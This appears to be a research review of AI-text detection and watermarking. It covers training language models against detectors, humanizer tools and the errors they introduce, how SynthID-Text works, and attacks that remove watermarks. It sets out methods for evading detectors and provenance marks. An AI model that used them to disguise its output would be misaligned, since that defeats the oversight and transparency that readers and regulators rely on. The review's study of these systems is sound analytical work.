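A model can lower its score on a detector by writing more like a human, which reduces the total variation distance (TV) between AI and human text and makes the text harder for any detector to recognize. It can also drift toward text that one particular detector misjudges. TV may then stay large, and a different detector can still recognize the text.

Nicks and colleagues had Llama 2 write pairs of passages and used a detector's scores to pick the more human-looking passage in each pair. They then trained the model to prefer those passages, with a KL penalty to keep it close to the original model. The AUROC of their main target, a RoBERTa classifier from OpenAI, fell from 0.84 to 0.63.

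This did little damage to fluency. The model's perplexity on human web text, a rough measure of how well it still predicted English, rose only from 8.7 to 9.0. In a similar run that reached an AUROC of 0.62, GPT-4 judged the new model's text more fluent than the original's 52% of the time, although human raters slightly preferred the original's. Stronger optimization reduced fluency more. When the AUROC reached 0.28, GPT-4 preferred the new text only 41% of the time, and one model trained very aggressively against GPTZero wrote nonsense.

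The table shows how two of the trained models fared against other detectors. Each number is an AUROC.

| Detector used for the test | Original model | Trained against RoBERTa | Trained against log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (large) | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Log-probability | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| DetectGPT | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| DetectLLM | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.77 |

The model trained against the log-probability detector lowered that detector's AUROC to 0.32, so low that reversing its verdicts would give 0.68. RoBERTa still detected the model's text as easily as before, so the model had exploited a weakness specific to the log-probability detector. Training against RoBERTa transferred better to some detectors. The AUROC of the commercial detector Originality fell from 0.99 to 0.69 even though the model had never trained against it, perhaps because Originality uses a similar kind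 of classifier. DetectGPT and DetectLLM, which work differently, were unaffected.

AUROC also understates how much such training can weaken a detector that has to avoid false alarms. In a test on creative writing, Nicks and colleagues trained another small model against Originality. The detector's AUROC fell only from 0.94 to 0.85, but the share of AI stories it caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell from 89% to 32%. A second round of training reduced that share to 23%.

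They concluded that people should stop relying on AI-text detectors. But they tested detectors from 2023, and some were already poor. On the original Llama passages, before any training, GPTZero scored 0.57 and Winston, another commercial product, scored 0.53.

*Residuals of Humanity* (Tommasel and Rodriguez, 2026) repeated the exercise with a more direct method called SHADE, which used RL to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The reward was one minus the detector's estimated probability that the text was AI-generated. The detector was a scaled-down copy of a strong entry in a 2025 detection contest. It classified 1 of 66 texts (1.5%) as human before the Llama model was trained, and 65 of 66 (98.5%) afterward.

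Those figures come from generating several drafts and using the detector to pick one. With a single draft, the trained model evaded the detector 59.1% of the time, so a good part of the success came from using the detector to choose among drafts.

The trained model's texts were also different in ways that had little to do with writing like a person:

| Average per text | Original model | Trained model |
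|---|---|---|
| Words | 551 | 374 |
| Sentences | 22.4 | 13.8 |
| Distinct words as a share of all words | 0.478 | 0.414 |
| Words used only once, as a share of all words | 0.339 | 0.258 |
| Reading ease (higher is easier) | 41.9 | 52.7 |
| Repeated two-word sequences | 0.138 | 0.223 |
| Repeated three-word sequences | 0.043 | 0.106 |

Shorter texts normally have a higher share of distinct words because they leave less room for repetition. These texts got shorter and the share still fell, so their vocabulary became less varied. Average sentence length rose from about 25 words to 27, so the improvement in reading ease must come from shorter words. Repetition alone doesn't explain the evasion, since another trained version repeated itself more and evaded the detector less often. The reward depended only on the detector's verdict, and no human readers judged the quality of the texts.

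Tommasel and Rodriguez entered two trained models in a 2026 contest with unseen detectors. The models came sixth and seventh, in the middle of the field, so their near-perfect evasion had been partly specific to the training detector. The evidence comes from only 66 texts and one small model, so the exact percentages matter less than the gap between evading the training detector and evading unseen ones.

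### How commercial detectors perform

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) found much better results for commercial detectors. They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, blogs, reviews, novels and résumés, and had four AI models write a matching passage for each. They also ran every AI passage through a commercial humanizer at its default settings. The ranges below cover results across genres and, for misses, across AI models as well.

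| Detector | False alarms | Misses on unaltered AI text | Misses on humanized AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0–0.8% | 0–2% | 0–5% |
| Originality | 0–2.2% | 0–4.5% | 2–21% |
| GPTZero | 0–2.4% | 0–7% | 26–77% |
| RoBERTa (base) | 31–78% | 0.5–51% | 15–95% |

The figures for unaltered text somewhat overstate the detectors' accuracy, because Jabarian and Imas chose the best threshold for each detector and genre using the same passages on which they measured accuracy. They also set a maximum false-alarm rate in advance. With a cap of 0.5%, Pangram still missed less than 0.4% of AI text. GPTZero missed all of it, because it gave about 0.7% of human passages such high scores that it could meet the cap only by flagging nothing.

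The last row helps reconcile these results with those of Nicks and colleagues. RoBERTa (base) is a smaller version of their main target. OpenAI trained both on GPT-2 output, and by 2025 the smaller one was almost useless even on undisguised AI text. Evading the larger one is therefore little evidence about whether Pangram can be evaded.

In tests from 2026, the leading detectors rarely flagged human writing. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found that Pangram and GPTZero correctly classified all 200 human texts and all 200 AI texts. In *IdeaLens* (2026), Pangram 4 flagged none of 10,000 web pages from 2019. Pangram 3.3.2, which its maker has since retired, falsely flagged one of 5,000 abstracts in a test by Nakajima and Mizuno.

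Miss rates vary much more. Pangram 3.3.2 labeled 6.5% of GPT-5's rewritten abstracts as fully human, but 79.8% of Muse-Glimmer's. The texts in *Synthetic Sources?* were easier to detect because the AI wrote them from only the first few words of a human text, while the rewritten abstracts kept the key points of a human original. Miss rates also depend on the humanizer or attack used. Across seven evaluations in *IdeaLens*, humanizers and attacks lowered the catch rate by an average of 4.9 percentage points for Pangram 4 and 42.6 points for EditLens-3B, an open detector. But *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram and GPTZero each missed more than 96% of humanized abstracts.

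### Fixed tricks and adaptive opponents

The humanizer that Jabarian and Imas tested was a language model with its own patterns, and it applied the same kind of rewriting regardless of the detector. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) found that a light rewrite by a small model made ChatGPT's answers easier to detect, apparently because the second model added its own patterns. A heavier rewrite moved the scores toward the middle of the scale but didn't make the answers look clearly human. A good detector can learn to recognize a fixed humanizer much as it learns to recognize another chatbot.

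An adaptive opponent keeps changing the text in response to the detector's scores. SHADE did this during training and again when choosing among drafts. Ren and colleagues also optimized their rewrites this way, and most of them got past Pangram. Jabarian and Imas expect a continuing arms race, but their results don't show how Pangram would do against an adaptive opponent.

SHADE's contest results suggest that keeping a detector hidden helps, but a hidden detector may resemble a public one closely enough for evasion to transfer, as it did with Originality. Training on a commercial detector's scores is also cheap. Nicks and colleagues spent a few hundred dollars on data and training.

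The detector's owner can respond by retraining. In *MASH* (2026), a detector retrained on text from one rewriting attack stopped nearly all of that attack, but became less accurate on unaltered text. Ren and colleagues' refitted detector also caught most of the rewrites, but they did not then let the attacker train against the new version, as a real attacker could.

If both sides kept taking turns, the process would resemble a generative adversarial network, in which a generator and a detector improve by training against each other. Nicks and colleagues compare their own method to one such round. Each round would remove some of the detector's blind spots, leaving the model fewer ways to pass other than writing more like a human. TV might then actually shrink, and other detectors would become less accurate too. This would still be evasion, but it would be much harder to undo than SHADE's short,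 repetitive texts.

Institutions that use detectors may not notice when AI text evades them. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports false-alarm rates for Pangram and GPTZero but no miss rates, because nobody knew which applicants had used AI. If the share of flagged essays fell one year, the university could not tell from the detector whether applicants had gone back to writing their own essays or found a better humanizer.

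## What evading AI-text detectors does to the text

Changing a text to get it past a detector could make it better, worse or neither. SHADE's texts, which came from a model trained against a detector, became simpler and more repetitive. But someone with a finished draft is more likely to paste it into a commercial humanizer than to train a model.

Public leaderboards rank humanizers by how well they evade detectors and by embedding similarity, which compares numerical summaries of what the draft and the rewrite mean. Changing one date can make the text false but barely affects such a summary. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026) checked the details directly in *Humanized but Still True?*.

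### Numbers, names and quotations

They took 33 AI-written texts from the October 2026 round of one leaderboard, including essays, blog posts, business emails and news articles, and rewrites of each by 11 commercial humanizers. A program extracted three kinds of detail from each source text and looked for them in each rewrite. It compared numbers and dates by value, so "$1.9 billion" matched "1,900 million". It accepted the name of a person or organization if a recognizable part survived, such as a surname or an acronym. Any passage of three or more words in quotation marks had to reappear word for word. Details that were missing or didn't match under these rules counted as altered.

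Twenty of the 33 sources contained at least one such detail, and each tool altered at least one in 35–65% of those 20 sources. In the September round, which used different texts, the range was 19–50%. The table shows how many details the tools altered, alongside results for an open humanizer that Wang and colleagues ran on other texts.

| Detail | Best commercial tool | Worst commercial tool | All 11 combined | Open humanizer (worst of four versions) |
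|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers and dates | 2 of 56 | 13 of 56 | 12% | 7 of 247 (3%) |
| Names | 0 of 23 | 8 of 23 | 14% | 4 of 378 (1%) |
| Quoted spans | 11 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 90% | 14 of 18 (78%) |

The 35–65% range somewhat overstates the damage the commercial tools do. More than half of their alterations were to quoted spans, and only six of the 15 quoted spans were statements by named people. The rest included sample lines for asking a manager for a promotion, and rewording one of those doesn't make anything false. When Wang and colleagues counted only numbers and names, the share of documents with at least one alteration was 11–58%, and it was still 20% or more for ten of the 11 tools.

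The audit also used only 20 documents per tool. At that sample size, the 95% interval around a rate of 35% runs from 18% to 57%, so the audit is weak evidence about which tool is best. Two AI systems checked the program's work, one of which had written the program, and no human annotator did. The other system agreed with the program on 26 of the 31 alterations it reviewed. Two of the five it disputed were exact unit conversions, which the program's rules count as changes.

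The program also missed some errors. One rewrite changed advice to rest two to three days before an event into advice to take it easy the day before. The program passed this rewrite because the value 2 appeared elsewhere in it, in "a second ride".

### Does better evasion cost accuracy?

Wang and colleagues tested whether the tools that evade detectors best also keep the fewest details, as expected if evasion required losing details. They decided in advance that support would require a rank correlation of −0.5 or lower between evasion and the share of details kept, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. The correlation was −0.46, with an interval from −0.65 to 0.08, so it met neither criterion. The estimate leans toward a trade-off, but the data are also compatible with no relationship. With only 11 tools, a rank correlation has to reach about −0.62 to be significant at the 5% level. The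 interval is probably also too narrow, because it accounts for the choice of source texts but not the choice of tools.

Among the individual tools, better evasion didn't consistently go with more altered details either. The tool that evaded best, with an average "human" score of 0.96 from seven commercial detectors, altered details in 65% of documents. But a tool that scored 0.87 altered them in only 35%, and the worst evader, at 0.13, did so in 55%. Even a strong correlation wouldn't prove a trade-off, because it would compare different products, and a badly built tool can be poor at both evading detectors and preserving details. A better test would vary how strongly one humanizer evades detection and measure whether its accuracy changes.

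A tool can reword a whole passage without losing many facts. The open humanizer, a model with 12 billion parameters, was instructed to keep every fact, number, name and quotation. On passages from US federal agencies, it kept at least 97% of the numbers and nearly 99% of the names, but it failed to preserve most of the 18 quotations, 13 of which were statements by named people. These results are only loosely comparable with those of the commercial tools, which worked on different texts. The best commercial tool lost only about 4% of numbers.

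But it's not clear that this model was much good at evading detectors. Wang and colleagues compared five detectors on 92 federal passages, each in three versions: the human original, an AI draft with the same content, and the humanized draft. One of the detectors, Jev, is a general-purpose model that gives a probability for each answer to a multiple-choice question, in this case who had produced the text. The numbers are AUROCs.

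| Detector | Human originals against AI drafts | Human originals against humanized drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| RADAR (trained against a paraphrasing model) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Binoculars | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| RoBERTa | 0.44 | 0.66 |

Humanizing made the drafts harder for Jev and RADAR to recognize but easier for the other three detectors. With each detector's threshold set to flag 5% of the human originals, the AI drafts got past a detector 77% of the time on average, and the humanized drafts 74%. These averages leave out RADAR, which Wang and colleagues added later. The open model kept its facts, but its humanizing didn't help the drafts get past most of these detectors.

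These results may not carry over to ordinary AI text, because the drafts came from a prompt that asked for stereotypical AI prose. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT also scored the drafts by 2026 models as more human than the human originals, and Wang and colleagues could not identify why. Jev led the comparison, but at a threshold of 0.5 it wrongly flagged 24% of the human originals. In a small pilot with the commercial tools' rewrites, it did no better than Binoculars or Fast-DetectGPT. The comparison did not include a current commercial classifier such as Pangram.

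### Fluency

A rewrite can keep every fact and still read badly. *DAMAGE* (Masrour, Emi and Spero, 2025) audited 19 humanizers and paraphrasing tools. All three authors work for Pangram Labs, which sells the Pangram detector and benefits if customers think humanizers work badly. They read samples from each tool and sorted the tools into three tiers. Then they asked GPT-4o whether the original or the rewrite was more fluent and coherent, using 25 samples per tool. If humanizing made no difference, GPT-4o should have picked the rewrite about half the time.

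| Tier | What the tools did to the text | How often GPT-4o picked the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Best | kept its tone, vocabulary level and complexity | 26% |
| Middle | lowered its quality but kept the message | 14.67% |
| Worst | added nonsense and often distorted the meaning | 2.67% |

Even the best tools usually made the text worse by this measure. But GPT-4o may favor prose that resembles its own, in which case it would score rewrites lower for sounding less like AI. Evading a detector doesn't always make text this much worse, since moderate training barely affected fluency in the experiments by Nicks and colleagues.

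The worst tools added strings of question marks, stray page numbers and invented citations, including one to "Westwood, 2013" in an essay about community service. Wang and colleagues' program would not have counted the false citations, because it checks only for details that were already in the source.

Fluency isn't a reliable guide to accuracy. In the 2026 audit, a tool from DAMAGE's worst tier preserved numbers and names best, altering at least one number or name in 2 of 19 documents, while a tool from the best tier did so in 10 of 19. Changes to the tools between the two audits may explain some of this mismatch.

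Masrour and colleagues also trained a detector on a small amount of humanized text. On academic essays, at a 5% false-alarm rate, humanizing lowered GPTZero's catch rate from 99.7% to 60.0%, but lowered the new detector's only from 100% to 98.3%. They then attacked the new detector with their own humanizer, trained on best-tier rewrites that the detector had missed. The attack made the text worse, with GPT-4o preferring the rewrites only 14.13% of the time (middle-tier quality), and the detector still caught 93.2% of them at its default threshold. A stronger attacker can do better, as Ren and colleagues did against Pangram.

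### People who write to avoid a flag

People who write their own text sometimes change it to avoid being falsely flagged as AI. Their text has no AI origin to hide, so any loss of quality is pure waste. They have some reason to worry. Johnston (2026), in *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?*, reports that editors screen submissions with imperfect detectors and that some writers say they were falsely accused.

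The evidence that people write worse on purpose is anecdotal and doesn't show how common the behavior is. *Contrariwise* (Hollandbeck, 2026) describes people who insert typos to prove that a human wrote the text, and *Writers are now deliberately making mistakes* (Pal, 2026) reports much the same. In *I Dumbed Down My Essay to Avoid Appearance of AI*, an opinion piece in Government Technology, a student describes swapping in simpler synonyms after a checker rated his own essay 38% AI.

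Surveys measure students' fear of being falsely flagged more than how they change their writing in response. Studiosity's *10,000 students tell university leaders 'we're caught in the crossfire.'* (2026) reports on a YouGov poll of 10,330 university students, in which 77% of those who use AI worried about being falsely flagged. One British student avoided "certain phrases, words and persuasive techniques" for that reason, but the summary doesn't say how many others do. Studiosity sells student support and commissioned the poll, as Times Higher Education's *Fear of being flagged by AI detectors drives stress among students* (2026) points out. *Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education* (2026) found that students on Reddit discuss detectors more than teachers do (31.9% against 20.4%), often because they fear being falsely flagged.

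Word counts give better evidence of what writers do. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (Geng and Trotta, 2025) analyzed the abstracts of papers posted on arXiv, a preprint server, from 2018 to 2024. In March and April 2024, researchers publicly named "delve", "intricate" and a few other words as signs of ChatGPT, and from April those words became less common. "Significant", which had attracted less attention, kept becoming more common. Geng and Trotta conclude that authors kept using AI but removed the conspicuous words.

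*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) attributes a similar pattern to newer models. In papers from CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction, "delve" went from 0.07 uses per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024 and back to 0.06 in 2026. But "underscore" kept rising, and the paper argues that authors who were hiding their AI use would have dropped more of the words. I find this unconvincing as stated, 

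because authors would only drop the words they knew to be suspicious. The timing also favors Geng and Trotta for the early drop, since it began before GPT-4o came out in May 2024. Newer models could still explain why the words stayed rare. Under either explanation, a monitor that counted these words would have flagged fewer papers without any fall in AI use.

The em dash, another supposed sign of AI, has not declined in the same way. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) found that it became more common in medical preprints, and *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) found the same in congressional press releases. Some writers may still be avoiding it while AI-assisted text pushes the total up. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), people who edited AI drafts toward their own style removed 23% of 254 em dashes but rarely changed words associated with AI. Avoiding em dashes may not help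 for long, though, because newer models may use fewer of them. In *为了去AI味，人类开始主动写烂文章了……*, a humorous column about people writing badly to seem human, 程 (2026) writes that GPT-6 Astra uses em dashes at an eighth of the human rate.

The one experiment on detection warnings found little effect. Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, had 21 people write opinion pieces with a chatbot and warned 12 of them that an AI detector would scan the result. Both groups mostly pasted in the chatbot's text, and their writing did not differ on any feature that Tabach measured. Judges shown one piece from each group and asked to pick the human-written one chose the warned writer's 54% of the time. That result is statistically significant if all 1,999 judgments are independent, but they cover only 41 texts, so a few unusual writers could account for it. Unlike students, the writers also faced no penalty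 if the detector flagged their work.

Writers who want to avoid suspicion have no safe style to adopt. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) compared student surveys with the reasons Wikipedia editors gave for tagging text as AI-generated. Students associated AI with neutral, unemotional writing, while the editors associated it with enthusiasm and a promotional tone. *Style as a Confound* found that detectors also disagree about professional editing, so leaving a text unpolished could make a detector more likely to flag it.

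### Old errors and new ones

A humanizer can get a text past an origin check without correcting any errors. Suppose a draft contains 20 numbers, two of them wrong. A tool alters 12% of the numbers, the average for the commercial tools, whether or not they are correct. On average, it will alter about two of the 18 correct numbers, although some of those changes will be harmless, such as rounding. It has a 77% chance of leaving both wrong numbers unchanged. If it changes a wrong number, it fixes the error only if it happens to produce the right value or drops the claim. A more faithful humanizer introduces fewer errors but also leaves more of the original ones in place.

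It is an inference that old errors survive, because neither audit planted mistakes in a draft and counted how many remained. Both audits found that humanizers introduce new errors. These are common, but the open model's results suggest that better tools could avoid most of the damage to numbers and names. An editor who suspects that a writer used a humanizer should check both quotations and figures against their original sources.

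## Watermarks and signed records of origin

A company that runs a language model can mark its output instead of relying on traces the model happens to leave in its prose. It can add a watermark, a statistical pattern put into the text during generation, which a detector can find with a secret key. It can also attach a signed record of origin to a file. Both are provenance monitors that need the provider's help, and both can work very well on text or files that nobody has altered.

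### How SynthID-Text works

SynthID-Text is Google DeepMind's watermark for text from its Gemini models, and Anthropic uses a version of it for Claude. A language model normally draws each token at random, according to the probabilities it has calculated. SynthID-Text leaves those probabilities alone and changes only how the draw works. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe the steps:

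1. A hash function, which turns any input into a random-looking number, combines the secret key with the last four tokens.
2. The resulting number fixes a score of 0 or 1 for every token that could come next. To anyone without the key the scores look like coin flips, but the same key and the same four tokens always give the same scores.
3. The program draws a set of candidate tokens from the model's probabilities and pairs them off. The higher score wins each pair, and a coin flip settles ties.
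4. The winners go into another round with a fresh set of scores, and so on until one token is left. That token goes into the text.

Most of the experiments used 30 rounds. The detector checks a text by using the key to recompute its tokens' scores and averaging them. It doesn't need to run the language model.

One round with two candidates is enough to show why this works. Suppose the two candidates are always different words. The winner scores 0 only if both candidates score 0, which happens a quarter of the time, so the average score rises from 0.5 to 0.75. How convincing that is depends on the length of the text. *TextSeal* (2026), which presents a different watermark, tests for SynthID-Text with a z-score,

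z = (S − Nμ) / (σ√N),

where S is the sum of N scores, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of a single score in unmarked text. Both are 0.5 here. A marked text of 100 words should total about 75, so z = (75 − 50) / (0.5 × 10) = 5. An unmarked text would do that well about three times in ten million.

Averaged over all possible keys, the tournament doesn't change the model's word probabilities. Suppose the model gives "overcast" a probability of 60% and "grey" 40%. If only "overcast" scores 1, it wins unless both candidates are "grey", so its probability rises to 84%. If only "grey" scores 1, the probability of "overcast" falls to 36%. If the two words tie, which happens half the time, it stays at 60%. The average is (84 + 36 + 60 + 60) / 4 = 60%.

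Readers don't seem to notice the watermark. Google compared watermarked and unwatermarked versions of Gemini on about 20 million live responses. The thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rates by 0.02%, and neither difference was statistically significant. Raters who compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions also had no significant preference.

The limit that Sadasivan and colleagues proved for AI-text detectors depends on how much human and AI writing differ. A watermark adds a difference that only the holder of the key can measure. It also makes false alarms easier to predict, because the scores of unmarked text are random by design. *VOW* (Luan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested an older type of watermark, in which the key sorts possible next words into green and red and the model favors the green. The detector was set to allow one false alarm in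 100,000, or about ten in a million. It flagged six of a million unmarked texts and caught 99.4% of marked texts that were 200 tokens long. Another scheme in the same test flagged 136 of the million, although its setting also implied about ten.

### Why facts and code carry little of the mark

In real text the two candidates are often the same word, in which case the tournament has no effect. If only a fifth of the words are free choices, the average score is 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.55, and 100 words give z = 1. About one unmarked text in six would score that high. Because z grows with the square root of the length, getting back to z = 5 would take 2,500 words. Extra rounds can't mark a word that has no alternative, but they add evidence from each free choice, so the real SynthID-Text needs less text than this.

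With one round and two candidates, a word's expected score is 0.5 plus a quarter of the probability that the candidates differ. That gives 0.62 for the choice between "overcast" and "grey", but only 0.505 when the model is 99% sure of a word. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger and more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next word, which could make their text harder to watermark.

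Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia". The next word has to be "Mathematica", so the watermark can't act there. The same is true after "2 + 2 =". Computer code has to be exact in many places, so it generally carries less of the mark than prose, although its comments can carry some.

Every's *Claude's Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026) illustrates watermarking with a 55-word paragraph in which eight words could easily have been different. Seven of those eight match the key in the watermarked version, and four match in an unmarked version. An unmarked paragraph would match seven or more about 3.5% of the time, so one paragraph isn't much evidence. A detector that doesn't run the language model also can't identify the eight words, so it has to score the other 47 too, which add only noise.

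The watermark therefore depends on places where several words would do, but many errors occur where only one word is right. In "NATO has 30 members", the only correct number is 32. A model unsure of the number might give both 30 and 32 a substantial probability, and the tournament would then choose between them. But the key is as likely to favor 30 as 32, so a high score is not evidence that the number is right.

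Correcting the error hardly affects the watermark. Changing "30" to "32" alters the score at that position and at the next four, whose seeds depend on it. In the one-round example with 100 words, that would lower z from 5 to about 4.75. A paraphrase that kept the "30" but changed almost every other phrase could remove the watermark without correcting the error.

Some watermarks can cause errors. VOW raises the probability of green words, and where only one word is right, this sometimes pushes the model toward a wrong one. In tests by Luan and colleagues, the watermark lowered a small model's accuracy on school math problems from 81.1% to 78.0% and the share of programming tasks it solved from 54.9% to 50.0%. A weaker setting reduced accuracy less but made the mark slightly harder to detect. SynthID-Text has a similar tradeoff, because using more than two candidates in each match strengthens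 the mark but somewhat lowers text quality.

### Claude's watermark and the European rules

Anthropic published its account on August 14, 2026, after announcing that new Claude models would watermark their text. It applies the watermark worldwide because it has no durable way to limit the watermark to one region. The watermark contains nothing about the user. With the key, Anthropic can estimate how likely it is that Claude wrote part of a text, but it can't tell whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it. It also can't recognize text from another company's AI.

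Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that communications teams who use Claude to clean up or translate their own press releases could leave an AI watermark in the text. The warning is right about translation, since Claude chooses every word. Light proofreading is less likely to leave a detectable watermark, because only Claude's corrections can carry it and there may be too few of them.

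A missing mark isn't evidence of human writing. According to Anthropic's support page *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Claude's text may have no detectable mark if it is very short, if somebody has paraphrased or translated it, or if the model that wrote it did not yet have marking. Several older models may also mark text unreliably when a developer changes certain default settings.

In October 2026, OpenAI announced a text watermark for ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU, and let API developers opt in. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* that OpenAI's own tests showed editing can weaken the watermark.

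Both companies are responding to Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which took effect on August 2, 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide* sets out its two main duties:

- Providers must make AI output machine-readable as AI output, using methods that are effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". Systems that only assist with minor editing are exempt.
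- Deployers, the organizations that use these systems, must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody holds editorial responsibility.

Under the exemption for reviewed text, a deployer doesn't have to disclose AI origin if somebody has taken responsibility for the content, even if the reviewer missed errors. A provider's mark doesn't satisfy the deployer's duty to disclose, because readers can't see it.

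The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice two days before the rules took effect. About 190 organizations have signed it, and 82 of them, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the part for providers. Companies that follow the code are presumed to comply with the law. Breaking the transparency rules can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The marking rules exempt very short text, according to Information Age. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), systems already on the market had until December 2, 2026 to comply, and a company that builds on another firm's model may rely on that firm's marks.

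### Signed metadata

For files such as images, Claude attaches a content credential, a signed note in the file's metadata that follows the open standard C2PA. The signing software computes a fingerprint of the file and signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the file and whether it has changed since. To forge a credential, someone would have to obtain the private key or trick the signer, which is much harder than imitating a writing style.

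Signed metadata is easy to remove. Converting the file, saving it again or taking a screenshot can strip it, and copying text out of a document leaves it behind. Companies therefore combine it with a watermark for images. The metadata gives a clear record of origin, and the watermark may remain after the metadata is gone. OpenAI has attached C2PA metadata to its generated images since 2024, and in 2026 it added Google's SynthID watermark, which Google designed to survive screenshots, resizing and compression.

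C2PA can also record a human origin, which a watermark can't do. Some camera makers use it to sign photographs as the camera takes them. But a valid signature doesn't mean the content is true. A camera can sign a photograph of a staged event, and Claude can sign a chart with wrong figures.

A provider could instead keep a copy of everything its model writes and search the archive for matches. Dathathri and colleagues point out that this would require storing every user's conversations, which raises privacy concerns.

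### Removing a watermark in theory and in practice

A user with a marked text might try to remove the mark without making the text worse. A watermark is called strong if nobody with limited computing power can do this. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, proved that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions:

1. The attacker has a quality check that can tell whether an edited text is still at least as good a response to the prompt.
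2. The attacker has a way to make small random changes that preserve quality reasonably often. Repeating such changes must also lead, within a practical number of steps, to something close to a random sample of all the good responses.

The attacker makes a small change, keeps it if the essay still passes the quality check, and repeats. If the detector falsely flags 1% of good unmarked essays, then only about 1% of all good essays match the key by chance. The edits don't depend on the key, so after enough of them the text is close to a random good essay and has about a 99% chance of evading the detector. The attacker doesn't need to know the key or how the watermark works.

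The attack can change the essay's meaning as long as the final version would get the same grade, so it is less useful to someone who wants to keep particular claims. If a prompt has only one good answer, the attack can't replace it with another good one, but there are also no alternatives to choose among when embedding a watermark.

The quality check in the first assumption is a defect monitor. If it misses false claims, the attacker's edits can remove the watermark but introduce errors. The proof guarantees evasion without a loss of quality only to the extent that the attacker can recognize quality. Better tools for finding errors would therefore also help people remove watermarks, which is why Zhang and colleagues expected AI progress to favor the attacker.

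The attack lowered the average z-scores of three watermarks in Llama 2 text from between 3.5 and 8.2 to between 0.7 and 1.6, below the usual threshold of 1.645 for a 5% false-alarm rate. GPT-4, which was not used in the attack, compared the edited texts with the originals on a scale from −1 (strongly prefers the original) to +1 (strongly prefers the edited text). For the texts on which the attack succeeded, the averages were between −0.07 and −0.09, a slight loss of quality.

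Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, replied that neither assumption holds well in practice. To test whether repeated edits lead to a random good text, they took two responses to the same prompt, edited one up to 1,000 times, and asked a sequence of three language models which response the edited text had come from. If the edits had produced a random good text, the models would have had to guess. The models identified the right response in all 4,555 tests.

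They also doubt that small edits can turn any good text into any other while keeping every version in between good. Turning *Star Wars* into *The Lord of the Rings* one phrase at a time would probably produce some incoherent mixtures along the way, which a strict quality check would reject.

To test the quality check, the researchers had people judge 795 edited texts and compared automated judges' ratings with theirs. The best automated judge had an F1 of 0.77 but was too expensive to run at every step, so the attacks used a weaker one. The attacks removed the watermark 26% of the time, averaged over three watermarks and seven ways of editing. Human reviewers then checked some of the texts from successful attacks and found that about 60% were worse than the originals. Counting only texts that kept their quality, the attacks succeeded about 10% of the time.

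These results show that this kind of attack was hard to carry out with the tools available, but they do not disprove the theorem. A text can lose its watermark long before it loses all resemblance to the original, so the test of origins offers only limited reassurance. Sentence-by-sentence edits removed one of the watermarks 75% of the time, or 49% after the correction for quality, even though every edited text in the earlier test was traceable. Harel-Canada and colleagues add that they had only ten volunteer reviewers and that better automated judges could make the attacks work. Their judges were models from 2025 or earlier, so a current attacker would probably have a better one.

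### Why robustness tests disagree

Ordinary paraphrasing is simpler than a long series of checked edits, and it often works better. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (Tamim and Khan, 2026) tests whether watermarks are good enough for use in court, and also quotes results from WaterPark, a 2025 benchmark by Liang and colleagues. The table compares these results with the tests of VOW.

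| Test | Unedited marked texts caught | Caught after paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| VOW, by Luan and colleagues | 99.4% (200 tokens) | under 10% |
| SynthID-Text in WaterPark | 99.8% | 49.8% (moderate paraphrasing) |
| Open-source SynthID-Text, by Tamim and Khan | 6 of 30 (50 tokens) | 1 of 59 |

Paraphrasing made watermarks much harder to detect in all the tests, but the results for unedited text conflict. Text length explains much of the conflict. Tamim and Khan's texts were only 50 tokens long, and random variation in the average score is twice as large at 50 tokens as at 200. In the one-round example, with every word a free choice and a limit of one false alarm in 100,000, a detector would miss more than four in five watermarked texts of 50 words but almost none of 200 words.

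Detection results also depend on the threshold. Tamim and Khan's detector classified a text as marked if its average score was above 0.53, unmarked if it was below 0.47, and uncertain in between. All 24 texts it failed to catch were classified as uncertain. Its scores were so close together that moving the threshold by 10% changed 93.6% of its classifications. It used the same cutoffs for texts of any length, whereas VOW's detector requires a higher share of green words in shorter texts.

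Tamim and Khan also used different software, an open-source version of SynthID-Text with a 9-billion-parameter model, and they say they can't draw conclusions about Google's production system. Their sample was small too, and the 59 paraphrases in the last column all came from the six texts that the detector had recognized at first. Their results are good evidence that the setup they tested would be useless in court, but not that Google's system misses 80% of Gemini's unedited text.

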